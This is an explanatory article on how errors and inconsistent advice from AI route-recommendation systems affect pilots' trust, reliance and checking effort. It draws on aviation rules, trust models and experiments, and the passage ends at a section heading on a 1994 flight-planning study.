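# Loss of pilot trust in AI route recommendations, and the effort of checking them

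## How a route change is decided and what a recommendation system adds

A diversion is a landing at an airport other than the planned destination. Bad weather, a technical failure, a sick passenger or a closed airport can force one. Individual pilots make few diversions. The 32 pilots from German airlines who took part in *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) had made a median of 1.5. A route-recommendation system is software that proposes a change of route or a diversion airport to a pilot, a dispatcher or an operator on the ground, who then decides.

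Such software helps only if people act on its good advice and reject its bad advice. A pilot who has seen it err several times, or change its answer for no visible reason, might hesitate over its next proposal, spend effort cross-checking it, and eventually ignore the software in the emergency where it would have helped most. The opposite failure, in which pilots follow bad advice too readily, is also plausible.

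### Who decides

In the United States, the captain and the dispatcher share the decision to release an airline flight. The dispatcher is an airline employee on the ground who plans flights and follows their progress. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulation printed in *Responsibility for operational control* (2014) makes them jointly responsible for preflight planning, delay and release. AirlineGeeks' *Airline Dispatchers* (2025) describes this arrangement as current. Once both have signed the release, both must agree to any amendment, according to the FAA's guidance circular for airlines, *Part 121 Air Carrier Operational Control* (2016).

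In the air, authority shifts toward the captain. The FAA (2010) stated in a legal interpretation that the captain keeps ultimate authority during flight, and that a dispatcher may declare an emergency alone only when the captain cannot be reached. In Europe, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012) also gives the pilot-in-command final authority over the aircraft.

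Air traffic controllers are involved because the new route has to fit around other aircraft. The US rule *Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions*, in the eCFR, requires a captain to get an amended clearance before leaving the cleared route, except in an emergency or in response to an order from the aircraft's collision-avoidance system. In both cases, the captain must tell the controller as soon as possible.

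A recommendation can therefore reach one of these people and not the others. If the captain's tablet shows one recommended airport and the dispatcher's screen shows another, they have to settle the difference by radio or text message when both are short of time. According to the FAA circular, a dispatcher may be watching several aircraft at once, and an emergency greatly increases the workload.

### What they weigh, and how long they have

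*Resilience Through Appropriation* (Zhang, Storath and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with eight experienced pilots about diversions. All eight mentioned weather, four mentioned distance, and four mentioned the number and size of runways. Three mentioned fuel limits and three mentioned free parking spots. Some also mentioned the political situation, ground transport to the original destination, and whether the airline had its own staff and equipment at the airport. One pilot, imagining a landing without landing gear, wanted to know whether the local fire service could lay a carpet of foam and evacuate 180 people.

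The airline's wishes also count, and they can conflict with safety. In its circular, the FAA tells airlines that business objectives must not override the safety concerns of the captain or dispatcher. The circular followed a fatal accident in January 2000, after which US accident investigators wanted airlines to stop suggesting that a flight continue for the sake of the schedule.

A German charter flight that July shows this pull. Hapag-Lloyd flight 3378 left Crete for Hanover, but its landing gear failed to retract and fuel consumption rose sharply. The crew planned to land at Vienna. Soll, Proske and colleagues (2016) recount in *Decision-Making Tools for Aeronautical Teams* that the copilot then calculated that they had less fuel than expected, but the crew kept to Vienna, passing other airports on the way. The engines stopped, and the captain glided the aircraft to the ground 600 metres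 short of the runway. A few people suffered minor injuries. In the interview study, Zhang and colleagues say they think the captain chose Vienna over nearby Zagreb because it was probably better for the company. In their accident report, Austrian investigators blamed, among other things, a failure to develop alternatives. A ranked list of airports could at least have shown the crew some.

That crew had time to reconsider, but others have far less. According to the FAA's *Firefighting of General and High-Energy In-Flight Fires* (2023), a hidden fire that nobody fights may leave as few as 15 to 20 minutes to land the aircraft, and a fire that spreads above the cabin ceiling may be uncontrollable within 8 to 10 minutes. The extreme case is US Airways flight 1549, which lost nearly all thrust after hitting geese over New York in January 2009. The FAA's account of the accident, *Airbus SAS A320-214*,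 gives three and a half minutes from the bird strike to the touchdown on the Hudson River. Controllers offered four runways at two airports, and the captain took none of them. The pilots finished nine of the fifteen steps in the first part of a three-part checklist. They also ignored a string of traffic and terrain alerts because they were overloaded and had no thrust to respond with, not because they distrusted the alerts.

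### FOR-DEC

Airlines teach pilots to make decisions in a fixed order of steps so that they do not seize on the first idea. The best-known version in Germany is FOR-DEC, which several other European airlines also use. A working group from Lufthansa and the German Aerospace Center devised it after 1992. The letters stand for Facts (what is the matter?), Options (what could we do?), Risks and benefits (what are the pros and cons of each option?), Decision, Execution (who does what, when and how?) and Check (is everything still all right?). The hyphen marks a pause for the crew to ask whether they have missed anything before they commit.

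Fourteen German-speaking pilots answered a short questionnaire from Soll and colleagues. All had used FOR-DEC successfully, mostly in complex situations with time to spare. Eight found it counterproductive when time was short or they could see only one solution; one cited a fire on board with an airport close by. An instructor captain also said that pilots use the method to justify a decision and often leave out the final check. The sample is small and self-selected, but the complaint about time came up again in the interview study, where pilots said that in urgent cases they mostly test whether the first available option will work and take it if it does.

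Collecting the facts causes much of the delay. One pilot in those interviews described printing the weather on tiny slips of paper and then calling up the approach charts one at a time. A pilot in the Munich study by Zhang and colleagues said a crew can "spend hours doing FOR-DEC" while carrying fuel for half an hour. A recommender removes most of this work. It also changes the order of the steps, because the pilot sees a preferred option before going through the facts and has to work backwards from it to judge it.

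### How the software ranks airports

NASA's Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, for example, a research system for ground operators, estimates the risk of landing on each runway within 200 nautical miles and proposes the best. *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* (Sadler, Battiste and colleagues) lists the factors it uses: distance and turns on the way, weather en route and on the approach, the number of people living under the approach path, runway length and width, landing speed, crosswind, braking conditions and terrain.

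A simpler and common design is a weighted sum. For each airport *a* the software computes

S(a) = w₁s₁(a) + w₂s₂(a) + … + wₙsₙ(a)

where each s is a subscore for one criterion, such as crosswind, and each w is the weight of that criterion. The airport with the highest total becomes the recommendation. The Munich assistant works this way, with subscores that punish a missed limit more heavily than they reward a comfortable margin.

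The example below shows how a recommendation can seem wrong to a pilot even when the arithmetic is correct. The limits match those in a mock-up from the interview study, but the airports, weights and readings are invented. Each subscore is the margin within the limit divided by the limit, and a shortfall counts triple.

| Criterion | Weight | Limit | Airport A | Airport B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to landing | 0.5 | under 40 min | 24 min: 0.40 | 28 min: 0.30 |
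| Crosswind | 0.3 | under 15 knots | 14 knots: 0.07 | 10 knots: 0.33 |
| Runway to spare | 0.2 | over 200 m | 300 m: 0.50 | 220 m: 0.10 |
| **Total score** | | | **0.32** | **0.27** |

The software proposes A. A few minutes later, a new report puts the crosswind at A at 16 knots, two knots higher than before. The crosswind subscore drops from 0.07 to −0.20, the total for A drops from 0.32 to 0.24, and the software now proposes B. The proposal changed because of the triple penalty for crosswind above the limit. If the slope were the same on both sides of the limit, A's total would have fallen only to 0.28, and A would still have scored higher than B.

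The calculation is correct, but a pilot who sees only the ranking sees the recommendation change without explanation, possibly after the crew has told the controller, the cabin and the dispatcher about A. If the next report puts the wind back at 14 knots, the recommendation changes again. The inconsistency that matters for trust is advice that changes without a reason the pilot can see, or that conflicts with another source. A designer could show how close the scores are, or have the software keep its first proposal until another airport leads by a set amount. With the second option, the software will sometimes keep proposing a slightly worse airport.

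### Other ways for advice to look inconsistent

The data may be old, or two feeds may disagree. NASA's planner draws on airport weather reports, storm radar, turbulence and icing forecasts, and reports from other pilots, which arrive at different times. For example, the mock-up in the interview study shows a Frankfurt weather observation from 11:20 beside a forecast from 05:00 the same day. A crew that has just heard a newer broadcast from the airport will find that the software's ranking does not match it, and may not know which is out of date.

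Differing definitions cause similar trouble. Pilots in the Munich study asked whether the time to an airport included the approach, and whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. A pilot who counts these differently from the software will get a different number, though both numbers can be right.

Fixed thresholds turn a gradual change into a sudden one, as in the worked example. They can also be set where pilots would not set them. The Munich assistant marked a slightly wet runway in red although pilots considered its braking conditions acceptable. Thresholds may also change with the type of emergency. A crosswind of 16 knots is usually unremarkable but may be critical after an engine failure, so a warning can appear even though the wind has not changed. In that case the new advice is better than the old, provided the pilot understands why it changed.

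The model also leaves out some relevant factors. When Hamburg closes, Hanover is the usual alternate, and a formula based on distance, fuel and weather will rank it highly. But many other crews bound for Hamburg will choose it too. One interviewed pilot who had faced this situation landed at an airport along the route instead, because waiting in a queue over Hanover could have burned the fuel that kept other options open. The Munich assistant had no figure for traffic. A pilot who knows about the queue will consider its advice poor, even though the designer may think the system is working as specified. Zhang and colleagues quote the same pilot doubting that any system could cover every such factor, which seems right, at least for details like foam carpets and parking spots.

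### Trust, reliance and their failures

Research on automation distinguishes trust from reliance. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, treat trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that the system will help them in an uncertain situation. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, which here means acting on the system's output. A person can have one without the other. For example, a pilot with no time to think may follow software she rates poorly, while another pilot may rate the software highly but never use it.

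Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. A route adviser might rank airports well in ordinary weather but badly when a major airport closes. A pilot who trusted it equally in both situations would trust it too much or too little in one of them.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley gave these failures their standard names. Misuse is overreliance, which here means following the system when it is wrong. Disuse is ignoring or switching off a system that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. A low acceptance rate does not by itself prove disuse, because pilots should turn down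 bad recommendations. A researcher has to know whether the advice was good before calling its rejection a failure.

Sadler and colleagues add two measures of what pilots do between seeing a recommendation and acting on it. Verification means looking at the data behind the recommendation, such as the airport weather broadcast or the approach chart. Exploration means looking at airports other than the recommended one. A computer log can record both, so researchers do not have to rely on what pilots remember.

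### What checking costs

A check is worth making when

p × C > c

where p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, C is the cost of following a wrong one, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose a bad choice costs 40 minutes of extra flying and a check takes four minutes. The check then pays once the chance of error exceeds one in ten. This assumes that the check would catch the error. If it catches only half of them, the threshold doubles to one in five.

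The pilot does not know p and has to guess it from experience, so inconsistency can do damage even when the software is correct. The flip from A to B in the example involved no error, but a pilot who cannot see the reason for it may reasonably raise her estimate of p and start checking proposals she would earlier have accepted. Experiments would have to measure how far people's estimates move after such events.

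How much harm the check can do also depends on the situation. On a calm flight with plenty of fuel, spending four minutes on it does almost none. The FAA circular warns that with a hidden fire on board, starting the descent a couple of minutes late might decide whether the aircraft is lost. But C is also enormous in that case, so the formula doesn't easily justify skipping the check.

A separate calculation shows whether the software still saves time. It does so on average only if

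r + q × v < u

Here r is the time to read a recommendation, q the share of recommendations the pilot checks, v the time per check, and u the time the decision would take without the software. As an illustration, suppose u = 240 seconds, r = 20 seconds and v = 240 seconds, so that checking a recommendation means redoing the whole decision. A pilot who never checks saves 220 seconds per decision. One who checks half the recommendations takes 140 seconds on average and saves 100. At q = 220/240, or about 92%, the software saves no time on average, and a pilot who checks everything takes 260 seconds, 20 seconds longer than without the software.

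The result depends heavily on v. If the screen lays out the relevant data so well that a check takes 120 seconds, the software saves time even for a pilot who checks every proposal. If the pilot redoes the decision and then tries to work out why the software's proposal differs, v might reach 480 seconds, and the saving disappears once the pilot checks 46% of proposals. A participant in the Munich study feared something like this, predicting that a pilot who wanted both to question the computer and to use everything it offered would "need ages to figure it all out." The formula also overstates the saving in one respect, because it leaves out the time to find another airport when a quick check ends in rejection.

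Averages can also hide the problem. A pilot might accept nine routine proposals unchecked and check the tenth because it concerns an engine failure. Her average time per proposal is 44 seconds, which looks excellent, but she spends 260 seconds on the emergency, more than she would have needed without the system.

### The sequence to test

The worry about lost trust has four steps: the advice is inconsistent or wrong, the pilot hesitates, the pilot cross-checks more, and finally the pilot stops using a system that would have helped. Hesitation should appear as longer decision times, cross-checking as more verification and exploration, and disuse as rejecting good advice or not consulting the system at all. Sadler and colleagues describe a similar pattern, in which people first expect too much of automation and then stop relying on it when it disappoints them. Parasuraman and Riley are more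 cautious. They say that trust, workload and risk all influence whether people use automation, but that these factors interact and individuals differ so much that use is hard to predict.

There is no known accident or trial in which a crew went through all four steps with a route recommender. Each step therefore needs separate evidence, and each observation may have a cause other than lost trust that has to be ruled out. A slow crew may be busy, a pilot who cross-checks may be doing what FOR-DEC teaches, and a pilot who ignores a display may, like the crew over the Hudson, have no time to respond to it.

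## Experiments on trust after errors and inconsistent answers

Most experiments on trust after errors use students or other volunteers who learn the task on the day they are tested. The results show fairly clearly that errors lower trust, but less clearly how far it falls, whether people then stop using the software, and whether contradictory advice lowers trust as much as wrong advice.

### What a fault does to trust

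In 1992 Lee and Moray published an experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants ran two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual control. They completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) report in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* that trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped steeply after both faults. In Lee and Moray's statistical model, trust on each trial depends on trust on the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault occurred.

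Lee and Moray also proposed that operators choose between automatic and manual control by comparing their trust in the automation with their confidence in doing the job by hand. An operator who loses trust in the pump controller may therefore keep it on because she expects to do worse herself.

Muir and Moray reported in 1996 that operators used automation they trusted and rejected automation they distrusted. The less operators trusted the automation, the more closely they monitored it. These findings fit well with the concern that pilots who lose trust in route recommendations will spend more effort checking them. However, the findings are correlations, and monitoring a pump, as these operators did, takes less effort than rechecking a diversion.

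Yang and colleagues measured trust after many more errors. After looking at 150 pictures, 75 participants completed 40 trials in which they had to say which of two pictures they had seen before. In each trial, they chose a picture, received a recommendation from an automated aid, chose again, learned whether their final answer was right, and rated their trust from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. The aid's failures changed trust more than its successes did.

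Trust also fell further after bad advice when the participant's final answer was wrong. It rose more after good advice when the participant's own first answer had been wrong. If pilots react the same way, they will lose less trust in the software after a bad proposal that they catch than after one that sends them to the wrong airport.

### A model of loss and recovery

A simple model shows how such gains and losses add up. Let trust T lie between 0 and 1. After a success it rises by a(1 − T), and after a failure it falls by bT. If the software is right with probability p, trust stops drifting when the average gain equals the average loss:

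p × a(1 − T) = (1 − p) × bT

Solving for T gives the level at which trust settles:

T* = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The table uses a = 0.05 with two values of b. All of these values are illustrative.

| Reliability of the software | Settled trust, b = 0.30 | Settled trust, b = 0.075 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 95% | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| 70% | 0.28 | 0.61 |

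With b = 0.30, a failure weighs six times as much as a success, and trust settles well below the software's actual reliability. Trust stays fairly close to that reliability when b = 0.075, which lowers the ratio to 1.5. The experiments support weighting failures more heavily than successes, but they give little reason to prefer b = 0.30. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) assumes a ratio of 1.5, citing a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, but does not test it.

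In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 30 people worked with a robot on two construction tasks. One failure in each task lowered trust by 19.5 and 20.1 points out of 100. The first drop left trust a little below where it had started, so one failure lowered trust somewhat more than one success had raised it.

Trust recovers slowly if the steep values are right. One failure lowers it from 0.60 to 0.42, and it takes seven successes in a row to bring it back to about 0.60. Pilots divert so rarely that a system that advises only on diversions might never make seven recommendations to the same pilot. Routine reroutes could supply the successes if the pilot takes good advice about a thunderstorm as evidence that advice after an engine failure will also be good, though it may not be evidence of that.

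One flaw in the model is that a failure lowers trust just as much after a thousand proposals as after ten. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) avoids this with a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. In the simplest version, trust is S/(S + F), where S counts past successes and F counts past failures, with each failure weighted more heavily than a success. If each failure counts six times as much as a success and reliability is 90%, trust again settles at 0.60. But after 100 proposals, ten of them bad, one more failure lowers trust only to 0.58.

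Yang and colleagues report that the Beta model predicts people's trust ratings better than earlier models. If so, an AI adviser's errors in its first weeks at an airline affect pilots' trust far more than the same errors two years later.

### Giving up on a better adviser

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which participants' pay depended on the forecaster they chose. In the first, 361 participants played admissions officers and had to predict how well business students would do. Some saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model along with the true results. Some made 15 forecasts themselves, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more students. A second task, used in two of the studies, was to rank US states by the number of departing airline passengers.

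Human forecasts contained 15–29% more error than the model's for the students and 90–97% more for the states. Yet in all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it. Across the five studies, the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it outperform the human.

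Seeing mistakes also lowered people's confidence in the model more than their confidence in themselves. In the first study, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, while people who had watched it make forecasts rated theirs at 2.49. Confidence in their own forecasts barely changed after they had watched themselves make larger mistakes than the model's.

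Dietvorst and colleagues illustrate the idea with a driver who forgives her own bad detour but stops trusting a satnav that makes the same mistake. They did not test that case, and their participants had to accept the model for all ten forecasts or for none, whereas a pilot can accept one proposed route and refuse the next. In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same researchers found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts. Pilots can always change a proposed route, so the 2015 results probably overstate how readily they would abandon a route adviser.

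Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that the 2015 paper concerns what happens after people see an algorithm err. Other researchers have often cited it as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. In Logg, Minson and Moore's experiments, people preferred advice from an algorithm to advice from a person.

In a later paper, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Jackson Lu, Xin Qin and colleagues pooled 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. According to National Law Review's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No*, they found that people resist AI in some contexts and readily prefer it to human experts in others, such as forecasting stock trends.

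The narrower finding, that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err, has held up better. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* (Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, 2026) reports four experiments on blatant mistakes, which it defines as those that even people with little expertise confidently recognise. Participants avoided both a forecasting model and a language model more after blatant mistakes than after equally large mistakes that were harder to spot. But they avoided a person who made a blatant mistake much as they avoided the algorithm, which weakens the 2015 claim that people forgive humans more easily than algorithms.

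Pilots' trust in a route adviser may depend less on the size of an error than on how obvious it is. Trust could fall more if the adviser proposes a runway that the crew knows is closed than if its ranking wastes ten minutes of fuel on every flight without the crew noticing.

### Winning trust back

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, asked students at Cameron University to look for a camouflaged soldier in slides of terrain, with help from an automated aid. At first the students thought the aid was trustworthy. After watching it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation raised trust and reliance even when the aid did not deserve them. Such explanations can therefore turn disuse into overreliance, and designers who add them to diversion advisers have to check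 for both.

When the construction robot apologized with a sad face, it regained 44% of the lost trust in one task and 38% in the other. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven preregistered studies that people avoid algorithms partly because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms cannot learn from mistakes. Telling people that the algorithm learns reduced this avoidance.

Promises to improve carry a risk, though. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) describes an experiment by Nesset and colleagues in which a robot promised to do better and then failed again. Trust fell further than when the robot had offered no response to its failure. An airline should probably make sure an update has fixed the adviser before telling its pilots that it has.

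### The 70% threshold

Losing trust in software does harm only if the software is more reliable than its users believe. The usual benchmark comes from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, which compared how people performed with imperfect diagnostic aids and with no aid. People did better with an aid if it was more than about 70% reliable, and worse if it was less reliable than that.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, which puts the performance threshold at around 75%, notes that people may keep depending on an aid below that level even though they would do better to ignore it. This overreliance is the opposite of what the four-step sequence predicts.

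Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, examined cross-checking by pooling 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once with help from an imperfect alarm. With each ten-point rise in the percentage of alarms that were true, the share of alarms people acted on without checking rose by about seven percentage points, and the share they checked fell by about five. The two shares were equal when about 70% of alarms were true. For the system's silences, the equivalent point was about 60%. Schuler interprets the closeness to Wickens and Dixon's figure as a sign that people check roughly when they should. The data on checking come from only three articles for alarms and two for silences, so these crossover points could easily change.

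Even so, the slope suggests that if reliability drops from 90% to 80%, people check about five more proposals in a hundred. At 240 seconds per check, the figure used in the earlier time calculation, that adds about 12 seconds per proposal on average. An effect of this size would not by itself make the software useless.

People seem to stop using a system completely only when it performs much worse. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014) in a simulated control room of a chemical plant, where between 10% and 90% of alarms were true. Most participants who could not check the alarms ended up either responding to nearly all of them or ignoring nearly all of them. They ignored nearly all of them only when half or fewer were true. When participants could check, both of these patterns largely disappeared, except at the lowest reliability. Pilots can nearly always check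 a proposed route if they have time, so they are less likely to ignore every proposal on an ordinary flight than in an emergency that leaves no time to check.

The 70% figure does not transfer directly to route advice, because an alarm is either true or false, while a proposed diversion airport can be second best. In the worked example, A scored 0.32 and B scored 0.27, so a crew that went to B would have lost little. To call a route adviser 70% reliable, someone must first decide how much worse than the best airport a proposal must be to count as wrong.

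### When the adviser contradicts itself

An adviser can be wrong but consistent. For example, software that always ignores traffic will propose Hanover every time Hamburg closes, and a pilot can learn to correct for that. Tabatabaei and colleagues tested whether people lose less trust in a robot that repeats the same error than in one that makes different errors. Their 54 participants solved six puzzles with a robot that failed in three of them. For 18 participants, the robot made the same mistake all three times, either freezing, putting a piece in the wrong place, or failing to pick one up. The other 36 saw all three kinds of mistake.

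Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 out of 7 after the first failure. After that, whether the robot repeated the same failure or made different ones had no significant effect on trust. People who had seen varied failures rated the robot as less intelligent after the second failure, but this difference had disappeared by the third. According to the paper's abstract, repeating the same failure led to smaller drops in both trust and perceived intelligence. That claim is stronger than these tests support, at least for trust. There was clearer evidence that acknowledging a mistake helped, as trust was higher when the robot did so after misplacing or failing to grasp a piece.

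This experiment compares different kinds of error. To isolate inconsistency, researchers would need an adviser that gives defensible answers but keeps changing them, like the switch from A to B when the crosswind rose by two knots. None of the experiments above did this. The update model gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose the software is right 90% of the time, but the pilot counts 10% of all its answers as errors because they are correct changes he or she cannot explain. The pilot then sees 80% reliability. With the steeper values, trust settles at 0.40 instead of 0.60, although the software is no less accurate.

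Language models add a further source of inconsistency, because they normally draw each next word from a set of probabilities and so can answer the same question differently. The weighted sum, by contrast, always gives the same ranking for the same inputs. *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania* (2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on the interpretation of statistical results. The models treated results differently depending on which side of a conventional cut-off the results fell, and some of their interpretations were "not only incorrect but also highly erratic." Newer and larger versions were not necessarily better. Models have improved a great deal since, and interpreting statistics is a very different task from choosing an airport. No known experiment has given a language model the same diversion many times and counted how often its choice of airport changed.

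Such a count would be useful because conflicting answers can be more common than wrong ones, and people can notice a conflict without knowing which answer is better. Suppose a model proposes the best airport, A, with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, independently each time. If the captain and the dispatcher both ask, they get different answers with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, or on nearly one diversion in five, even though each answer is wrong only one time in ten.

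A designer can remove the contradiction by generating one answer and sending it to both screens. That answer would still be wrong one time in ten, and the crew would lose the contradiction as a sign that the case was uncertain.

Distrust may also spread from one tool to another. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice had 36 people watch two gauges during a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had its own aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. The results suggest that participants did not judge the aids separately. Pilots could therefore distrust a good route adviser because another application on the same tablet is poor.

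### What pilots do with conflicting information

*An Examination of Pilot-Reported Trust and Response to Information Conflicts* surveyed 108 airline, corporate and private pilots online about times when information sources on the flight deck had disagreed. Conflicts about weather were the most common, typically between a certified system in the instrument panel and an uncertified application on the pilot's tablet. Most pilots trusted the certified system, citing its accuracy, its reliability, how recent its data were, and what they knew about the source.

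The pilots also said they had acted on the certified system because their training and the rules required it, and because it was showing the more hazardous situation. Since reliance depended partly on rules and caution, pilots could choose the panel over a route adviser on a tablet in most conflicts even if the adviser had never made an error. A researcher who looked only at how often they followed the adviser might mistake this for lost trust. However, the pilots were answering from memory, and they may more readily remember conflicts in which the official source turned out to be right.

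In *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018) had 22 pilots fly an approach to Munich by hand in a simulator. The pilots had to turn left 3.8 nautical miles before a radio beacon. For half of them, the needle pointing to the beacon wrongly swung round eight miles before it, as if the aircraft had just passed over the beacon. Each pilot flew the approach once with and once without a message from the controller that the aircraft might be under cyber-attack.

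| What the pilot met | Workload (0–100) | Turned at the right place |
|---|---|---|
| Correct needle, no warning | 24.1 | 11 of 11 |
| False needle, no warning | 48.9 | 4 of 10 |
| Correct needle, false warning | 37.0 | 8 of 11 |
| False needle, correct warning | 41.7 | 7 of 10 |

Without a warning, the pilots with the false needle rated their trust in the aircraft's systems at 3.95 out of 7, against 5.49 in the other group. They spent 47% of their measured viewing time on the navigation displays, against 27% in the other group. This extra checking left less time for the basic flight instruments, with 35% of viewing time spent on speed, altitude and attitude, against 60%.

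Gontar and colleagues say that, despite the extra looking, more than half of the pilots with the false needle and no warning thought they had overshot the beacon and turned at once. These pilots followed the faulty instrument but afterwards reported low trust in the aircraft's systems. A low trust score on a questionnaire after a flight therefore does not show that the pilot was sceptical when deciding.

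The false warning did not significantly lower trust, but it raised workload, drew attention away from the basic instruments, and preceded three wrong turns. Each pilot received only one such warning, so the experiment did not test the effect of repeated false warnings.

The pilots with the false needle were also far more experienced, averaging 6,063 flight hours against 951 for the others, because Gontar and colleagues assigned pilots at random without balancing for hours. Experienced pilots might rate aircraft systems lower in general. If that explained the whole gap in trust, a similar gap should have appeared on the flights with a warning, but the difference there was not significant. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because the trust analysis included only 20 pilots.

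### From students to crews

Errors probably reduce trust among professional crews too, since trust fell after errors in very different tasks and was lower among the simulator pilots with a faulty instrument. The size of the drop may not carry over, and some details have not been replicated even in the laboratory. Muir and Moray found that trust grows first out of faith, then dependability, then predictability. When Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the procedure with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, they did not find that order.

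Expertise could make people either less or more willing to rely on an algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people who knew more about the subject relied less on a forecasting rule and performed worse as a result. That fits Lee and Moray's account, because experts have more confidence in their own judgement, as airline captains presumably do. But Müller-Trede and colleagues found that boosting participants' expertise weakened their tendency to avoid an algorithm after blatant mistakes.

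The most encouraging evidence from people at work comes from logistics, which resembles dispatching more than a memory test does. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe research by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals used an imperfect AI planning system. Their trust grew over time because they learned to anticipate its suggestions and make small adjustments. One would hope that dispatchers, who see many flights a day, would learn to use a route adviser the same way, but a captain who diverts once in several years doesn't get enough practice to do so.

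Feedback may be the largest difference between these experiments and flying. Yang's participants learned after every trial whether their final answer was right, and those who watched Dietvorst's model saw the true result after every forecast. A crew that lands safely at one airport never finds out how a landing at another would have gone. Pilots would therefore not recognize many bad recommendations as errors, and would give some good ones no credit. They would have to judge the software mainly by what they can see from the cockpit, such as a closed runway, an outdated wind report, or a proposal that changes while they are still briefing it.

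## The 1994 experiment in which pilots checked a poor route suggestion

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave airline pilots a computer that proposed new routes around storms. They picked one case because they knew the computer would propose a poor route. The pilots had seen no problems with the software before that case. Ten pilots received the proposal automatically. Nine of the ten looked at alternatives in detail, and four of the ten chose the proposed route anyway.

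### The Flight Planning Testbed

The software was the Flight Planning Testbed, a research program that ran on a Macintosh with two colour screens. Smith, Layton and McCoy say in *Graphical Interfaces for Cooperative Planning Systems* that they designed it after analysing how five airline crews worked in a simulator. One screen showed a map of the United States with the aircraft, the weather and the jet routes, which are fixed airways between navigation points. The other compared up to four routes by arrival time, fuel remaining and distance. Pilots could view the current weather or a forecast for one hour ahead.

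The participants were thirty male pilots from eight major airlines who had flown an average of 9,300 hours as commercial pilots. Neither their experience nor their familiarity with computers appeared to affect their performance. Each pilot spent about an hour and a half learning the software and a similar time working through four cases while thinking aloud. All the pilots worked through the cases in the same order.

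The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions:

- **Sketching only.** The pilot clicked on one navigation point after another to draw a route, and the computer filled in altitudes, times and fuel.
- **Route on request.** The pilot could also set a destination and the most turbulence and precipitation he would accept, and the computer found the shortest route within those limits.
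- **Automatic suggestion.** The pilot had both of these tools, but each case also opened with a route already on the screen. The computer had found it by allowing no turbulence and no precipitation. The researchers told these pilots that they could accept the route, keep the original one or develop their own.

The table gives the number of pilots out of ten in each group. "Explored" means a pilot worked out detailed routes in more than one general direction, such as north and south of a storm.

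| Case | Measure | Sketching only | Route on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Took the computer's northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | Explored | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Took a slower southern route | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Explored | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | Took the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | Explored | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | Took a northern route | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | Explored | 6 | 5 | 9 |

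### Where the computer helped

In Case 2, a flight from Oakland to Joliet, near Chicago, met a solid line of thunderstorms eight minutes after take-off. The southern storm looked smaller than the northern one, which made a southern detour tempting, but the southern routes had headwinds, used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Four of the ten sketching-only pilots chose a southern route, compared with one pilot in the other two groups combined, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant.

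Part of the trouble was that three of the sketching-only pilots never opened the wind map. But the ten pilots who could request a route looked at the winds even less. Only three did so, and nine of the ten still went north. So the computer's help did not depend on their checking the relevant data. It may also have involved some luck, because the computer searched for the shortest route, while it was the wind that made north clearly better. Smith, McCoy and colleagues note in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, an earlier and fuller report on the same pilots, that the two detours were nearly equal in length.

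### The route between two storms

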